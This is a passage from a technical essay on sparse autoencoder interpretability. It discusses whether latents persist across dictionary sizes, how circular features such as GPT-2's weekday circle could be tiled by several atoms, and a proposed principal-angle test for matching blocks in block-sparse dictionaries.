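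A third test used hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents recovered both broad and narrow features best, and some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and came back at larger ones. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent was active on 96% of test words starting with "ab", as well as on other words starting with "a". At 2,048 latents, the main "a" latent was active on only 24% of the "ab" words, because another latent combined "a" with "ab". At 131,072 latents, the "a" latent was back to 95%. This is a plausible answer to Leask and colleagues, whose Einstein latent may be a blend that a larger or less sparse SAE would separate. But size may not be the main cause, because the larger SAEs also had more active latents. When Peng and colleagues gave the small SAEs the same number of active latents, the temporary loss disappeared.

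### What the theory implies for a circle

The simplest irreducible feature lies in a plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so some combination of them cancels out. If K is at least two, the condition on the directions therefore allows at most two atoms per plane. With non-negative strengths, two atoms can represent only the points in a wedge of that plane.

Atoms outside the plane don't help if the circle is centred at zero. Two opposite points on the circle add up to zero. Each is a non-negative sum of at most K atoms, so together they give a non-negative sum of at most 2K atoms that equals zero. Under the condition, every strength must then be zero, which is impossible because the points are not at zero. The postulate is therefore false for any network that contains a centred circle.

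A displaced circle is different. Suppose a circle of radius 1 has its centre at a height h above the origin, along a third direction. Three atoms pointing at the corners of a triangle drawn around the circle can reach every point on it with non-negative strengths. If h = √2, the three atoms are exactly perpendicular, which satisfies the condition easily. As h shrinks towards zero, they come closer and closer to cancelling out. (If the displacement is within the circle's own plane, two atoms are enough once the origin lies outside the circle.)

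The displaced case is probably more realistic, since the weekday circle in GPT-2 varies in intensity and looks more like a cone. Under the theory, it would be three one-dimensional features. It is still irreducible under the definition of Engels and colleagues, because they allow the tester to shift the origin and the remaining two coordinates still depend on each other. The postulate can therefore be true of a network that has some irreducible features.

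The three atoms aren't unique either. Rotating the triangle around the circle gives an equally accurate and sparse dictionary of the same size. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply because none of the three atoms is ever active alone. Different seeds could therefore produce different triangles, but the usual matching rule would seldom detect the difference. With h = √2 and a random rotation, each atom has a partner above the 0.7 threshold about 94% of the time and never has more than one, so even the strict matching rule would accept the match. An SAE's three atoms would match those in all five larger SAEs about 75% of the time, if each of those also used three. So displaced circles would also produce a persistence rate of 70%.

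A stricter threshold would help separate the two explanations. At 0.95, randomly rotated triangles would match in only 37% of comparisons, while latents aligned with true single directions should still match nearly every time.

Peng and colleagues argue that curved features can arise from single directions. They took twelve month-related latents, recorded their values for all 366 dates, and found that these values alone reproduce the curved arrangement of the calendar. They did the same for colours with eight latents. However, twelve latents that tile a circle would produce the same pattern. If each latent were active only in its own month and equally strong, the months would all be equally far apart, with no calendar order. The order has to come from latents whose values overlap or vary together, and irreducible features are defined by that kind of dependence.

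### Tiling among the features that do not persist

Roughly 1,200 of the 4,096 latents did not persist. If all of them tiled circles with four latents each, they would represent 300 circles. The other latents would represent about 2,900 single directions, so circles would make up 9% of features. With 30 latents per circle, the share would be 1.4%. These figures illustrate shares that are consistent with the experiment. They aren't estimates, because latents can fail to persist for other reasons, such as being blends that larger SAEs separate.

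Peng and colleagues found that common latents are more likely to persist, as their theory predicts. But tiling would also produce rare latents, because a latent that covers a thirtieth of a circle is active on only a thirtieth of the circle's tokens. Persistence therefore doesn't rule out tiling among the latents that disappear or, at a threshold of 0.7, among those that remain.

### From embedding models to inner layers

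Training teaches an embedding model to place related texts near each other, while the activations in a language model's inner layers feed further computation, such as calendar arithmetic. A network could keep single directions in its final summary of a text and still use circles in earlier layers. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream, the running total that a language model's layers read and add to, as a natural next test.

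Gerasimov and colleagues provide part of that test, since they trained SAEs of three sizes on inner layers. The share of stable latents in layer 7 of GPT-2 hardly changed with size:

| Latents | Stable share | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 44.7% | about 7,300 |
| 32,768 | 44.0% | about 14,400 |
| 65,536 | 43.2% | about 28,300 |

The number of reproducible latents nearly doubles each time, which fits the recovery principle well. This growth also explains how the percentage of overlap can fall while the number of shared latents rises. The pattern isn't universal. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the unstable share jumped from 10% to 47% when the SAE grew from 32,768 to 65,536 latents. These comparisons are between seeds at one size, so they don't show whether a small SAE's latents reappear in larger ones.

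Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control. The stable share fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions could still score highly. A tester should run the same control on blocks.

### A matching test for blocks

Because a block's axes are arbitrary, the tester has to match whole subspaces instead of individual atoms. The standard comparison uses *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of U and V form orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of UᵀV, and rotating either set of axes doesn't change them.

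The tester should look at the largest angle. Two planes that share a single line have a first angle of zero even if they are otherwise perpendicular. When the dimensions p and q differ, two scores are useful:

containment = ‖UᵀV‖² / min(p, q)

equality = ‖UᵀV‖² / max(p, q)

Here ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared cosines. A plane that lies inside a three-dimensional subspace has a containment of 1 and an equality of 0.67. For random six-dimensional blocks in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, both scores average about 0.008.

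The full test would have five steps:

1. Train dictionaries with several seeds, sizes, block widths and datasets.
2. Reduce each block to the directions that carry most of its variance. Otherwise, a circle in a block of width six would fail to match because of its four spare dimensions.
3. Pair blocks one to one by their largest principal angle, and use containment to find blocks that have split or merged.
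4. Run both dictionaries on the same tokens, and check that paired blocks are active together and contribute similar vectors. Two blocks can share a plane and use it for different things.
5. Repeat the irreducibility check in every run, and count only the features that pass consistently.

Seeds alone would not catch every error. If two features often occur together, every seed may merge them, and the merged block will look perfectly stable. Changing the data is a better check, for example by training on texts where the two seldom coincide. The expected results are:

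| Contents of the block | New seed | Wider blocks | Data where the parts seldom coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One irreducible feature | Same subspace | Same subspace, perhaps inside a larger one | Same subspace |
| Features merged because they occur together | Same subspace | Same subspace, perhaps with additions | Separate blocks |
| Features merged for lack of blocks | Different partners | More partners | Different partners |
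| One direction plus spare dimensions | Same line, other dimensions differ | Same line, more spare dimensions | Same line |

The tester should publish the matching rate beside the prevalence figure, because different runs can produce the same prevalence from different blocks. For example, two runs might both give a prevalence of 5% but have only half of their irreducible features in common. The reproducible share would then be about 2.5%, and the identical 5% figures would partly reflect a bias shared by both runs.

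Nobody seems to have published this test on block-sparse dictionaries. Jerpelea and Ananthram repeated their training ten times, but on artificial data, where they could compare blocks with known features. The closest comparison on a real network, by Gerasimov and colleagues, concerns large groups of ordinary SAE latents. Fel and colleagues varied the width and number of blocks for DINOv3 but reported averages such as stable rank, which can match even if no individual block reappears in another dictionary. Their dictionaries span nine widths and four sizes, and Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on GPT-2 with three seeds, so a first version of the test may need little new training.
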